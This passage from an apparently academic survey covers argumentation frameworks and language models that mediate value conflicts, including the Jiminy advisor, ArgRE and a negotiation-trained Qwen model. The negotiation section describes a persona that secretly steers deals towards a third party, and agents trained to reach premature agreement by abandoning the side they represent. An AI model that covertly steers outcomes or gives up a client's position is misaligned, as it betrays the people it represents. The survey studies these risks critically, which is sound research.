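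They put customer protection first because European Union law requires banks to refund unauthorised payments at once. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, clarified that duty in October 2026 in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026). A fraudster posing as a buyer had sent a customer of a Polish bank, who was selling something online, a link to a copy of the bank's website. She entered her login details, and the fraudster took about €700 from her account. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent, but the court held that it had to refund her immediately. A bank may withhold a refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority. After paying, it may try to recover the money, but it must prove that the customer acted with intent or gross negligence.

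Customer protection therefore determines who holds the money during the dispute, but not who finally bears the loss. Chris's bank has already paid the refund and is trying to recover it, so Prajescu and Confalonieri justify their ranking with a rule for a stage that has already passed. They suggest that the bank could probably win only by proving gross negligence or fraud. In their framework, even that proof would fail if the analyst labelled it "due diligence", because an argument with this lowest-ranked value cannot defeat C1, however good the evidence is.

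Once the bank has proved gross negligence, it would be better to add that finding as a factual argument that attacks C1 than to move due diligence above customer protection for the second stage. Every audience ranks facts first, so the attack would succeed however the audience ranks the other values. If due diligence were moved up instead, ordinary carelessness would be enough for the bank to win, contrary to the law.

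The labels on C5 and B4 create a similar problem. Whether somebody hacked the account and whether Chris shared the login details are questions of fact, and both could have happened, as in the Polish customer's case. But the framework makes the two claims attack each other and lets the court believe whichever one promotes the value it prefers. If the analyst labelled both as facts, neither would win, and the burden of proof would decide the dispute. The bank bears that burden in a dispute about negligence, while in the wild-animal cases it falls on the person claiming the animal. An agent needs to know who bears the burden, which it can't learn from a ranking of values.

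The law does supply a balance that somebody with authority has already struck. The Court of Justice (2025) described the payment directive as balancing the interests of customers and banks. In the Court of Justice's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-70/25* (2026), Advocate General Athanasios Rantos pointed out that the legislature had left member states no discretion to add exceptions to the immediate refund. An agent handling such complaints doesn't have to choose between customers and banks, because the directive sets whose interests prevail at each stage.

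### Stakeholders who write their own norms

The law leaves many decisions open, particularly for devices people use at home. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose a component that advises such a device by consulting a "moral council" of everyone with a stake in its behaviour. They name it after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience.

Jiminy represents each stakeholder by a set of norms, which are if-then rules of three kinds. A *regulative* norm creates an obligation, a *permissive* norm creates an exception to one, and a *constitutive* norm classifies a situation, as when a signature counts as a contract. The stakeholders don't have to share an ethical theory or even have one. Jiminy chains their norms into arguments and uses Dung's definitions to find the sets of arguments that can be accepted together. It is not a value-based argumentation framework, since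 it has no list of values, and Liao and colleagues state that they did not use value-based reasoning.

The running example is a smart speaker whose recordings reveal a serious threat to society. The manufacturer is registered in Norway. The three stakeholders supply these norms:

- The law: a device should comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.
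- The user: a device that collects personal data should protect privacy. A device that learns of a grave danger should report it.
- The manufacturer: a device that detects a critical danger should collect data without asking permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

Jiminy first derives a recommendation for each stakeholder separately. The law's is to comply with the law, the user's is to protect privacy, and the manufacturer's is to collect data without permission. The user's norms on privacy and reporting conflict, but in this model privacy attacks reporting and not the reverse, so privacy prevails. Since the three recommendations are incompatible, Jiminy tries three ways of resolving the dilemma, in a fixed order.

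1. It puts all the arguments into one graph, so that they can attack one another. Two options remain: collect data without permission and report the threat, or protect privacy. The general argument for complying with the law drops out, because it has no answer to the manufacturer's argument.
2. It pools the norms, so that one stakeholder's norm can trigger another's. The manufacturer's norm establishes that it does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. This new argument attacks collecting data without permission and so rescues the argument for complying with the law. There are now three options, one more than before.
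3. It applies norms of its own about which stakeholder takes priority in which circumstances. When a device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. When there is a critical danger, the law also outranks the user. One option survives: comply with the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat.

Pooling the norms made this dilemma worse, but it can also resolve a dilemma. Liao and colleagues change the example so that the law permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy, instead of requiring them to comply with the GDPR. This permission overrides both the user's demand for privacy and the manufacturer's demand for data, so the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat without ranking the stakeholders.

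The order of the three steps keeps Jiminy from favouring any stakeholder until it has to. For sensitive decisions, Liao and colleagues suggest stopping at the first step that removes the dilemma. For urgent ones, such as those of a self-driving car, Jiminy can keep improving its answer until a deadline. If the dilemma remains after all three steps, they suggest letting the device choose freely or giving it the obligations from a compatible set of options. In an arbitration, free choice would let whoever programmed the device's default behaviour decide the case.

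The decision also depends heavily on which obligations the designer treats as incompatible. In the example, complying with the law conflicts with protecting privacy, although the GDPR is itself a law that protects privacy. If the speaker had found no threat, a further priority norm would rank the user above the law. Jiminy would then tell the speaker to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR, but would reject the argument for complying with the law. A narrower norm, such as "answer a valid request from the police", would avoid this odd result and make clear to the user what is at stake.

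### Comparing the strongest objections

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, by Luis Marcos-Vidal, Giulio Antonio Abbo and Tony Belpaeme, gives an agent a way to decide without ranking either the stakeholders or a common list of values. It builds on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, according to which an action is permissible if one can justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. An objection counts only if it meets three conditions:

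- It is personal, so it concerns the interests of somebody whom the action affects.
- It is individual, so a person raises it on their own behalf and doesn't appeal to overall welfare.
- It is generic, so anyone in the same position could raise it.

In the example, a home robot knows that one member of a couple has secretly smoked a cigarette. The robot is now talking to the other member and has to decide whether to disclose the secret. Each person gives the information a weight for each value, on the kind of scale that Wyner and Zurek use for negotiation.

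| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The robot ignores weights below a threshold of 2, which removes the partner's concern for privacy. Under its rules, the subject of a piece of information can object to its disclosure on grounds of privacy, unless they have consented. Someone who would receive the information can ask for it on grounds of autonomy, because it would help them make informed choices. The smoker's weight for autonomy passes the threshold but supports no argument, since the smoker would not learn anything. The two remaining arguments are the smoker's for privacy, with weight 3, and the partner's for autonomy, with weight 2. The stronger argument defeats the weaker one, so the robot keeps the secret.

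The smoker ranks privacy first and the partner ranks autonomy first, so a VAF could not have settled this. The contractualist method settles it by comparing one person's weight with another's. This assumes that a weight of 3 means the same thing to both people, a much stronger assumption than a VAF requires.

The robot compares single reasons and never adds them up. If three adult children also wanted to know, each with a weight of 2 for autonomy, the total for disclosure would be 8, and the robot would still keep the secret. Scanlon's theory requires this because each objection must be made on behalf of one person. Unlike combining rankings by majority, this rule protects an individual from being outvoted on something that matters greatly to them. But it also means that any number of people with serious complaints can lose to one person whose complaint is slightly stronger. This seems right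 in the cigarette case, but it is harder to accept when an agent allocates a scarce resource and could help many people by placing a slightly larger burden on one.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues considered accepting only what every party accepts, as Wallner and colleagues do for collective agreement, but rejected this test as too conservative for moral decisions. They imagine an autonomous car that must either run over a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its bodywork. The pedestrian has an overwhelming reason for the car to swerve, and its owner has a weak reason against it. If each person accepts only their own side's argument, they accept nothing in common, and the car has no answer. Comparing the strength of their reasons would clearly favour swerving, but requiring unanimity lets the owner's weak reason block that decision.

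They also admit several limits. The method produces a one-shot verdict, so the partner cannot challenge the robot's reasoning or make the smoker reconsider. It judges each action separately, so the robot might be right to conceal each of fifty cigarettes and still end up helping to deceive the partner about something important. It also considers only the values on its list, so it would overlook the effect of smoke on the partner's health unless somebody had added it.

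The most serious limit for an arbitrator is that people can manipulate the weights. The robot discloses the secret if the partner claims a weight of 4 for autonomy, but if the partner claims 3, the two arguments defeat each other and neither is accepted. The robot would then presumably say nothing, which is what the smoker wanted, so a tie favors whoever benefits from inaction. Designers would usually set the weights or have the agent infer them from context, which prevents the partner from inflating a number but lets the designer decide who wins.

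The requirement that reasons be generic suggests a partial solution. The designer could assign weights to positions, such as "person with a secret" and "person who would learn it", before people know which position they will occupy, as with rankings collected for a vote. However, the robot would then treat a smoker who doesn't mind the disclosure like one who would be devastated, unless the one who doesn't mind had given consent.

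### Who authorised the priorities

Courts and legislatures have the best claim to impose a ranking of values on people who disagree with it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon justify letting judges decide by their values on the grounds that the majority of a properly appointed court should reflect the prevailing values of its society. An agent can use that authority only for questions the law covers. A bank's complaints agent can rely on the payment directive, but *Pierson v Post* does not entitle a home robot to put clear rules above a family's other concerns.

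Jiminy gets part of its authority from the stakeholders, who supply their own norms and can inspect one another's. But Liao and colleagues assume that somebody provides the priority norms, which rank the stakeholders, and in the smart-speaker example those norms determine the outcome. The design prevents a stakeholder from gaining priority through its own disputed description of a situation, but a manufacturer could still write the priority norms to suit itself. A regulator or the stakeholders together should therefore approve them before the device goes on sale.

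The contractualist method rests on a moral theory instead of an institution, and the theory is attractive for private disputes that no law settles. But Marcos-Vidal and colleagues concede that they link a higher weight only informally to a complaint that nobody could reasonably reject. The smoker's 3 beats the partner's 2 under an arithmetical rule, but a reasonable partner might still reject the principle behind it. An arbitrating agent should apply the law where it gives an answer, and use stakeholders' norms or a comparison of objections only for what remains.

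### People who are not there

Usually only two parties argue a lawsuit, though the decision affects many more people. If banks bear more losses from fraud, they may raise fees for other customers, whom neither Chris nor the bank represents. Legislators can consider such people when they write the rules, and appeal judges know that their decision will govern later cases. An agent that takes its ranking from precedents benefits from whatever care they took, but it also repeats their omissions, because courts rule only on disputes that somebody was able to bring.

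Jiminy is designed to represent stakeholders who are absent when a smart speaker has to decide, but somebody must still choose which stakeholders to include. The example has one set of norms for "the user", although members of a household may disagree, and none for a visitor whose voice the speaker records. Jiminy also recognises a situation as morally sensitive only if it matches a norm that somebody has written. Otherwise the device follows its ordinary programming, without considering any objection the visitor might have.

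The home robot does better in this respect, because it considers the smoker's objection while talking only to the partner. Its weakness is harms that no individual can complain about, because Scanlon's theory covers only considerations that concern the interests of affected individuals. If a monitoring drone disturbs nesting birds, somebody would have to decide whether the birds count as individuals who can object. If they don't, the drone is allowed to disturb them whenever a person has any reason for it to.

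### What the losing side is told

European law already sets a minimum standard for explanations. As Prajescu and Confalonieri note, the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and lets them request human intervention and contest the result. The EU's AI Act adds an explicit right to an explanation of decisions by high-risk systems, which include systems used by courts. Naming only the winning value would hardly meet this standard, because the loser also needs to know which of their arguments failed and what could change the outcome.

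The agent should tell Chris's bank that its claim about authentication is accepted but does not outweigh customer protection under the assumed ranking. If the agent gave the bank only Prajescu and Confalonieri's shorter list of accepted arguments, the bank would wrongly conclude that the court had rejected its evidence. With the law modelled correctly, the agent could explain more usefully that the bank lost because it had not proved gross negligence, and that it would need evidence of that to win.

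Jiminy can trace a decision back through its arguments and explain why it rejected the alternative. In the smart-speaker case, it can tell the user that the argument for privacy was defeated because the law takes priority in critical danger. It can add that reporting the threat follows one of the user's own norms, which may make the decision easier to accept. But it cannot explain why the law should take priority in such cases, because its priority norms come without reasons. A designer could attach a value, such as public safety, to each priority norm so that users at least know which value overrode theirs.

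The home robot cannot explain its decision to the partner without revealing that there is a secret. Even "I weighed your autonomy against someone's privacy" would be enough to start an argument. The robot can avoid this by telling everyone in the household, before any secret exists, that it does not pass on sensitive information about one person without that person's consent unless somebody else has a stronger reason to know. The partner can then object to this principle while nothing is at stake, and the robot does not have to explain its silence later.

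## Using language models to supply and judge the arguments

The methods described so far start from arguments, attacks and values that somebody has already written. A language model can write these from a transcript or a short description of the dispute. It can also speak for a party in a dialogue, or decide which side has won. A designer can give a model any of these jobs and leave the rest to people or to a formal engine, a program that applies fixed definitions to a finished graph.

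| Job for the model | What a formal engine can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Write the arguments | whether each argument has every part the scheme requires | whether the party would make the argument, or whether its premises are true |
| Assign the values | whether any ranking of those values fits the arguments a party accepts | whether an argument really serves its value |
| Find the attacks | which attacks change the outcome | whether two arguments really conflict |
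| Speak for a party | whether its statements fit the ranking or thresholds the party gave | whether it left out the party's best point |
| Judge the result | the whole result, given a graph and a ranking | whether the graph and the ranking are right |

Given a graph of arguments and a ranking of values, an engine can fully recompute the verdict, so there is little reason to ask a language model for it. Under the grounded rule, which *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) applies to decisions by language models, a finite graph has exactly one accepted set. But the engine will compute an equally exact answer if the graph includes an attack that a model made up.

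*ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents a system that divides the work similarly but uses numbers instead of rankings. A model writes arguments for and against a claim, such as that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, then states its confidence in each one when asked directly. These answers become base scores between 0 and 1, which a fixed function adjusts for the strength of each argument's supporters and attackers. Anyone can recompute the final strengths, but a party that disputes a base score cannot check it independently, because it comes only from the model's stated confidence.

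### A negotiation turned into a graph

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an engine to settle disputes over software requirements. Five agents running on the small model GPT-4o mini each argue for one quality: safety, efficiency, sustainability, security and privacy, or legal and ethical responsibility. Each agent writes requirements from the same project description. The program flags pairs of similar requirements, a model sorts these into duplicates and conflicts, and the agents negotiate the conflicts in pairs for up to three rounds. The similarity filter may miss some disputes, because requirements such as an encryption rule and a battery limit can conflict without resembling each other.

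A model then sorts the negotiation log into proposals, critiques and refinements, and three rules supply the attacks:

- A critique attacks the proposal that it rejects.
- A refinement attacks the earlier proposal that it replaces.
- A refinement attacks the critique that it resolves.

The main example is the perception system of a self-driving car, which has to combine data from several sensors. The safety agent needs time to check the result on two channels, while the efficiency agent has to fit everything into a 30-millisecond planning cycle.

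- A (safety): Combining the data may take up to 500 ms.
- B (efficiency): That exceeds the budget, and the limit must be 30 ms. B attacks A.
- C (safety): Use a fast path of 30 ms for 95 per cent of cases and a thorough path of 500 ms for anomalies. C attacks A and B.
- D (efficiency): The thorough path must run in the background, the fast path must succeed at least 99 per cent of the time, and there must be a fallback. D attacks C.
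- E (safety): Adopt a design that meets all of D's conditions. E attacks C and D.
- F (efficiency): Accept that design. F attacks B.

Nothing attacks E or F, so the engine accepts both. They defeat B, C and D, which leaves A without a surviving attacker. The accepted set is therefore {A, E, F}, which includes the 500 ms proposal that both agents had abandoned. The published diagram shows only E and F, but the text lists all three. Cheng and colleagues treat A as a record of the original intention, and a later step merges it into E.

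F's attack on B causes the trouble. It is the only one of the seven attacks that Cheng and colleagues attribute to a model's reading instead of a rule, and it looks like a mistake. The efficiency agent accepted the final design because it met the agent's 30 ms demand, not because the demand was wrong. Without this attack, B survives and defeats A, and the accepted set is {B, E, F}.

### Adding the missing values

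ArgRE uses Dung's definitions without any ranking of values, so every attack succeeds. It does record which quality each argument serves, however, and these labels are enough to build a VAF. The results for the example are:

| | No values | Safety first | Efficiency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven attacks | A, E, F | A, E, F | A, D, E, F |
| Without F's attack on B | B, E, F | A, B, E, F | B, D, E, F |

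The final design, E, survives in every case, so the agreement doesn't depend on whether safety or efficiency matters more. The ranking does determine whether 500 ms would have been acceptable by itself. Without the doubtful attack, only the safety-first party accepts A, as expected. Including the attack leads even the efficiency-first party to accept a limit nearly seventeen times its budget.

E wins because the engine always accepts an argument that nothing attacks, and only a later critique or refinement can attack a refinement. So if the rounds run out after a refinement, that refinement wins whether or not it answers the objection. The safety agent could have won by rewording its 500 ms demand, if the model reading the log had classed the new wording as a refinement.

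A designer could prevent this by letting a critique also attack any refinement offered in reply, until the critic withdraws the critique. The critique and the refinement would then attack each other, and a ranking of values could break the tie. The agents in the example would still agree on E, because the efficiency agent would withdraw its objections.

In most disputes in the test runs, no refinement answered the critique, and the proposal failed. About 85 per cent of the attacks were critiques of proposals, and about 6 per cent were refinements answering critiques. Each graph had roughly nine attacks, so on average it contained less than one answered critique.

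### What the ArgRE results measure

Cheng and colleagues ran the system on five case studies: the self-driving car, a cash machine, a library, a roll-call system and a bookkeeping system. Across 30 runs, none of the attacks the model suggested between separate negotiations reached the 0.85 confidence that the program required. The graphs in these runs therefore came from the three rules alone, unlike the graph in the main example.

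Three outside raters scored how well the system justified its decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. ArgRE averaged 4.32, against 3.07 for a version that merged requirements by priority without building a graph. But for ArgRE the raters saw the graph and a written trace of each decision, and for the other version they saw only the final list of requirements. The difference shows that the raters preferred some explanation to none. A plain summary of the negotiation would be a better comparison, and might have scored as high as the graph and trace. The raters also agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they judged just 21 requirements that both versions had produced, from three of the five cases.

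The program could trace the complete path back to the original proposal for 40.9 per cent of accepted requirements. The figure was 71.9 per cent for bookkeeping and 19.0 per cent for the self-driving case, where an auditor would most want that path. The final requirements covered 84.7 per cent of the applicable clauses in safety and security standards, compared with 98.2 per cent without the graph and about 48 per cent for two earlier systems. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the loss to details in superseded drafts that the final version did not repeat. Unanswered critiques probably contributed too, since they were much more common than refinements.

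In a further test, agents from separate negotiations criticised each other's accepted proposals. This created mutual attacks, so the choice of rule now affected the results. The cautious grounded rule rejected both sides of each new conflict and left them for a person to review, which reduced coverage of the standards to 78.3 per cent. The permissive preferred rule, with weights to choose between the possible sets, raised coverage to 86.2 per cent.

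Those weights are the closest thing in ArgRE to a ranking of values, but unlike with a ranking, the program adds them together. In the self-driving case, safety has a weight of 0.3 and every other quality 0.175, and the program picks the set of arguments with the largest total. Two efficiency arguments, worth 0.35 together, can therefore outweigh one safety argument, which a party that put safety first would not accept.

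### A judge with adjustable values

In ArgRE the engine decides which arguments survive. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, give that job to a model instead and let the user set the values it applies. Their system, CHAL, has a council of agents that argue from different theories of knowledge, such as empiricism or scepticism. A separate model, the adjudicator, scores each challenge and each reply for logic and for ethics, under a logical system and an ethical system that the user selects. Each side's total is

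total = w_L × logic score + w_E × ethics score, where w_L + w_E = 1.

A side wins the exchange if its total exceeds the other's by at least a chosen threshold. Otherwise the exchange remains unresolved. Suppose the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, the defender scores 0.5 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.2. The weights then decide the verdict:

| Weight on logic | Challenger | Defender | Verdict |
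|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | challenger wins |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | unresolved |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | defender wins |

Giovannelli and Kent found a reversal of this kind when an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural debated whether free will exists. They ran ten five-round debates under each adjudicator setting, and each debater started with the same beliefs every time. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator used logic alone or combined logic with duty-based ethics. The believer did better, with similar arguments, when the adjudicator used ethics alone.

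This is useful evidence that the judge's values can decide a debate, but whether free will exists is a factual question, which makes it a strange topic for an ethical judge. Just as a VAF ranks facts first, a mediator using CHAL should set the ethics weight to zero for factual exchanges and use it only for questions about what to do.

The council members also have an incentive to add arguments. With the default settings, CHAL calculates the strength of an agent's position as the average strength of its claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims. A single claim of strength 1 gives a position strength of only 0.5, while four claims of strength 0.7 give 0.56. This may help to explore a philosophical question, but in a dispute between neighbours it would reward an agent for adding several weaker objections that obscure a decisive one.

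Anyone can check the adjudicator's arithmetic, but not the scores behind it. Giovannelli and Kent warn that setting the ethics weight to zero does not remove a model's own values, which come from its training data and from human feedback. These values can still affect how the model rates an argument's logic. The settings therefore usefully specify which values the judge is supposed to use, but they don't guarantee that it uses no others.

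### Training models to agree

A developer can train the negotiators instead of adjusting the judge. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, by having it bargain with a copy of itself. They used another model to write 1,100 dilemmas, from allocating a hospital's last ventilator to dealing with a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas. In each negotiation, the two copies received opposing personas from a list of 25 pairs, such as one that always chooses the cheapest option and one that invests heavily in quality.

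Training worked as follows:

1. The two copies negotiate for up to seven turns, and GPT-4o mini checks after each turn whether they have agreed.
2. If they agree, the trained copy writes up the solution, and GPT-4o mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they don't, the score is 0.
3. The program repeats this eight times for the same dilemma and personas, then compares each score with the group's average.
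4. It adjusts the model to make the dialogue in the better attempts more likely and the dialogue in the worse ones less likely.

The score measures "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. It does not directly measure how much of what each persona wanted is in the deal. The agents are also instructed to promote this goal, so the two sides share an aim that real opponents may not have.

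Some personas conflict only in style. In one pair, for example, one persona wants the answer as a formal business memo and the other wants it as a casual conversation. Success on those pairs is weak evidence that an agent can resolve conflicts of values. Another persona has the agent secretly steer the outcome towards a third party, and it seems unwise to reward a negotiator for reaching agreement with that persona.

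Anantaprayoon and colleagues compared the trained model with the original Qwen model and with a version trained for Collective Agency on open-ended questions, without negotiation. A different model, GPT-5.2, judged which answers better resolved 100 new conflicts. An answer won only if the judge preferred it in both orders of presentation.

| Comparison | Wins, most likely wording | Wins, random sampling |
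|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained against original | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| Negotiation-trained against trained alone | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| Trained alone against original | 39.8% | 41.8% |

The model trained without negotiation became worse at resolving conflicts than the original, so teaching a model good aims does not by itself make it a good mediator. But the experiment can't show that negotiation itself helped, because the two trained models also saw different questions, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test the parts of their method separately.

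During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average length fell from 2.3 to 1.9 rounds. The checking model counts an agreement only if both agents explicitly accept the same specific plan. Details may remain open, but shared principles without a plan do not count, and neither does giving in unwillingly. The checker is given the dilemma and each agent's latest message, but not the agents' personas, so it can't detect when an agent has willingly abandoned what it was supposed to defend.

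The scoring makes this more likely. Suppose seven of the eight attempts reach deals that score 4, and one ends without agreement and scores 0. The average is 3.5, so each deal is only 0.5 above it, while the failure is 3.5 below. The model learns to avoid deadlock even if the agent that refused was right to do so. Anantaprayoon and colleagues themselves warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

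One of their examples shows how an agreement can avoid a conflict without resolving it. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One persona defends confidentiality, and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes guiding the client to confess voluntarily, and adds that this ensures the prisoner's release. But if the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between the two values. Nobody asked the practical reasoning scheme's question of whether the other people involved will act as the proposal requires.

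The scores are also unreliable. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the dialogues, it gave the same score as GPT-4o mini to only 28 per cent of them, and the correlation between the two models' scores was 0.24. Anantaprayoon and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2's average score still rose with GPT-4o mini's, which is what training needs, but it rose only from 3.22 to 3.58 across GPT-4o mini's three highest scores.

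### Whether a model can speak for a party

A model that represents somebody has to argue from that person's values even when they differ from its own tendencies. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models on conflicts between Schwartz's ten basic values. In one, a government proposes total data surveillance to prevent terrorism. Each model answered neutrally, then from the viewpoint of somebody on each side, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist. A judging model scored how strongly each answer expressed the value at stake. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the supporter's answer scored highest, the neutral answer second and the opponent's lowest. When Zhang and colleagues told two of the models to follow a single supreme value, that value came first in all 20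 trials.

Models are therefore good at taking sides, but these tests check only one value at a time, while a VAF represents each party by a full ranking of values. In the diesel debate, Expert 1 and Expert 2 both put economy first and still disagreed about the ban, so a model given only their top value could not have represented both correctly.

Language models also support some values less readily than others. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to evaluate each value under a favourable and an unfavourable framing. The average evaluation of power and conformity was slightly negative even under the favourable framing. None of the ten models evaluated self-direction or universalism (Schwartz's term for concern for all people and nature) negatively, even under the unfavourable framing. A party that wants to defend an established hierarchy may therefore get a weaker case from a model than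 its opponent does.

Deadlines can also shift a model's priorities. When the prompt demanded an immediate choice and ruled out compromise, security rose and hedonism fell in all ten models' priorities. If a negotiation between the resident and the builder is about to time out, the agents may therefore give more weight to security than either person does. Repeating the party's full ranking in every prompt is an easy precaution, but these studies did not test whether it works.

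Models also tend to bring in values that nobody mentioned. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared human debates on 60 topics from Chinese competitions with debates that five AI systems generated on the same topics. The human debates drew on 4.9 of Schwartz's values on average and the generated ones on 5.4 to 5.6. The difference was clearer within single turns, where the systems appealed to a wider range of values. In the debate on whether love is a necessity, the human speakers kept mostly to universalism and benevolence, while one system also brought in pleasure, achievement, security and several others. In blind comparisons, judges from university debating teams chose the human debate as the more focused 74 per cent of the time.

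An agent misrepresents its client when it adds arguments the client never made, though wide-ranging appeals may make for good debating. If a resident complains about sleep and the agent adds arguments about property prices and children's schooling, the resident's position may survive under some rankings of values only because of those additions. The client should approve each argument before the agent adds it to the framework.

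### Finding a model's mistakes

An agent can find an invented attack by removing attacks one at a time and recomputing the result. Most removals change nothing, but removing F's attack on B in the self-driving example replaces A with B in the accepted set, so a reviewer knows to examine that attack. This check is quick because ArgRE's engine takes less than a second on graphs of under 30 arguments.

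There is very little evidence on how often models invent attacks. Cheng and colleagues inspected 20 pairs of arguments by hand and found no errors, but this tested their three rules rather than a model's judgement. When they lowered the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.5, the model added up to 18 attacks in the self-driving case, and they did not report how many were real. A developer could measure the error rate by including pairs that people have already judged compatible. Missing attacks are harder to find, and the party whose interests an attack would protect is best placed to point it out.

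The measured accuracy of value labels depends on the test. Li and colleagues had people label arguments with Schwartz's values and compared these labels with GPT-4o's. The model achieved an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 means no wrong or missing labels. A purpose-built system reached 0.82, though about a quarter of the labels it assigned were wrong. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators accepted 92 per cent of GPT-4o's labels for options in everyday dilemmas. Those annotators saw each label with the model's reasons and judged only whether it was appropriate, which is an easier test to pass than matching labels that people chose independently. Newer models may do better, but a developer should check this against independently chosen labels.

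One wrong label can make the agent miss a conclusion that the parties share. In Hal's case, argument C, that compensation prevents any infringement of Carla's rights, serves property. A model might reasonably label it "life", because the money lets Carla replace her insulin. For a party that puts property first, C then fails to defeat B, so B defeats A, and the agent wrongly reports that this party thinks Hal was not justified.

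The engine can detect this error if it is also given the arguments the party accepts. The party accepts both C and D, but the wrong label gives C the same value as D. D's attack on C then succeeds under every ranking, so no ranking allows the party to accept both. The agent should then recheck the labels.

A judging model's own ranking of values can be harder to see, because each verdict may look reasonable. Chen and colleagues made three models choose between two options in each of 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums. Overall, all three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. This might partly reflect the dilemmas, since people may ask strangers for advice when they already have good reason to leave a job or a relationship. The study also did not compare the models' choices with people's. But a couple who ask such a model whether one of them should move abroad for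 work should know about the tendency.

To test a model as a judge, a developer can give it cases in which two rankings of values lead to different results, such as whether Hal must compensate Carla, and present each case once with each ranking. If the model gives the same verdict under both rankings, it is probably applying one of its own. The developer should also swap the order of the two sides, since reversing the order of the options changed about 7.5 per cent of the choices in Chen and colleagues' study.

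A developer can test whether agents agree too easily by running many cases in which no deal should be possible and counting how often the agents announce one anyway. For example, if the resident and the builder both insist on every threshold, faithful agents should report a deadlock. In real use, the engine can compare each proposed deal with the thresholds the parties gave before the talks began, and send any deal that breaks one back to the person concerned.

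## Testing whether such a system resolves conflicts

An engine can confirm that a deal meets the thresholds the resident and the builder gave before their talks, but not that the drilling will stop at eight or that the resident will stop complaining. The computation is correct if the accepted arguments follow from the graph and the ranking, whereas the conflict is settled only if the people involved go along with the result and keep doing so. Both parties in Hal's case may agree that Hal could take the insulin, for example, while Carla is still furious about the money. Conversely, a coin toss sometimes settles a quarrel without any reasoning.

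### What to measure

A test of a mediating agent needs at least five measurements:

| Question | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do the parties agree? | Count the disputes in which every party explicitly accepts the same plan. | Agents that give in too easily. The test should include disputes with no acceptable deal. |
| Do they still accept the result later? | Ask each party separately after some weeks, and record who broke or reopened the deal. | Ratings that people give straight after the advice. |
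| What does each party give up? | For each party, list the thresholds it lowered and the arguments it accepts that the deal goes against. | Adding these losses up across people. |
| Do they understand the explanation? | Change a fact and ask the party to predict the new decision. | Asking whether the explanation was satisfying. |
| Does misreporting pay? | Rerun the dispute with false rankings, and judge the results by the true ones. | Assuming that everyone is honest. |

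The last test needs few runs when the list of values is short. Four values can be ranked in 24 ways, so each party has 23 false rankings it could report. In a dispute between three parties, trying all of these one at a time takes 69 extra runs.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for not relying on people's approval. A fluent explanation can make people more willing to accept a recommendation without showing what the recommendation was based on. An agent that combines several people's positions into one recommendation can also conceal whose priorities prevailed. The table should therefore list each party's losses separately.

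To find out what argumentation adds, a researcher also has to take every measurement on an otherwise identical system without argumentation. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model reproduces people's offers in the Ultimatum Game, but that result alone doesn't show what argumentation adds.

### How ELVIRA chooses who sees a photo

The main test case is a small conflict over a group photo. Somebody uploads the photo to a social network, and the other people in it would have chosen a different audience. Usually only the uploader can choose. The others can remove their name tags or ask for the photo to come down, but by then people may have seen it. In *ELVIRA*, Mosca and Such (2021) present an agent that recommends an audience to everyone in the photo. They assume that the people involved want to cooperate, so the agent isn't meant for malicious cases such as revenge porn.

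Each person has an ELVIRA agent, and the uploader's agent makes the recommendation:

1. Each person states a preferred audience, defined by how many links away a viewer may be and how close each link must be.
2. The candidates are these audiences and one compromise that nobody proposed. The people left out may get a blurred or cropped version.
3. Each agent calculates a utility, *u*, for each candidate. It adds points for wanted viewers who can see the photo and subtracts points for those who can't, with more points for closer friends. Unwanted viewers count for or against, depending on whether the person would rather share too widely or too narrowly.
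4. Each agent also calculates a value score, *v*. The person ranks four values, which have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The agent adds the weight of each value that the candidate promotes and subtracts the weight of each one that it demotes.
5. Each agent multiplies *u* by *v*. The uploader's agent adds up everyone's products and looks for the candidate with the highest total.

The four values come from Schwartz's theory, but ELVIRA gives them narrow meanings. A candidate promotes openness to change if it is the new compromise, conservation if it is the most private option, self-transcendence if it is what someone else wanted, and self-enhancement if it is what the person themselves wanted or is more useful to them.

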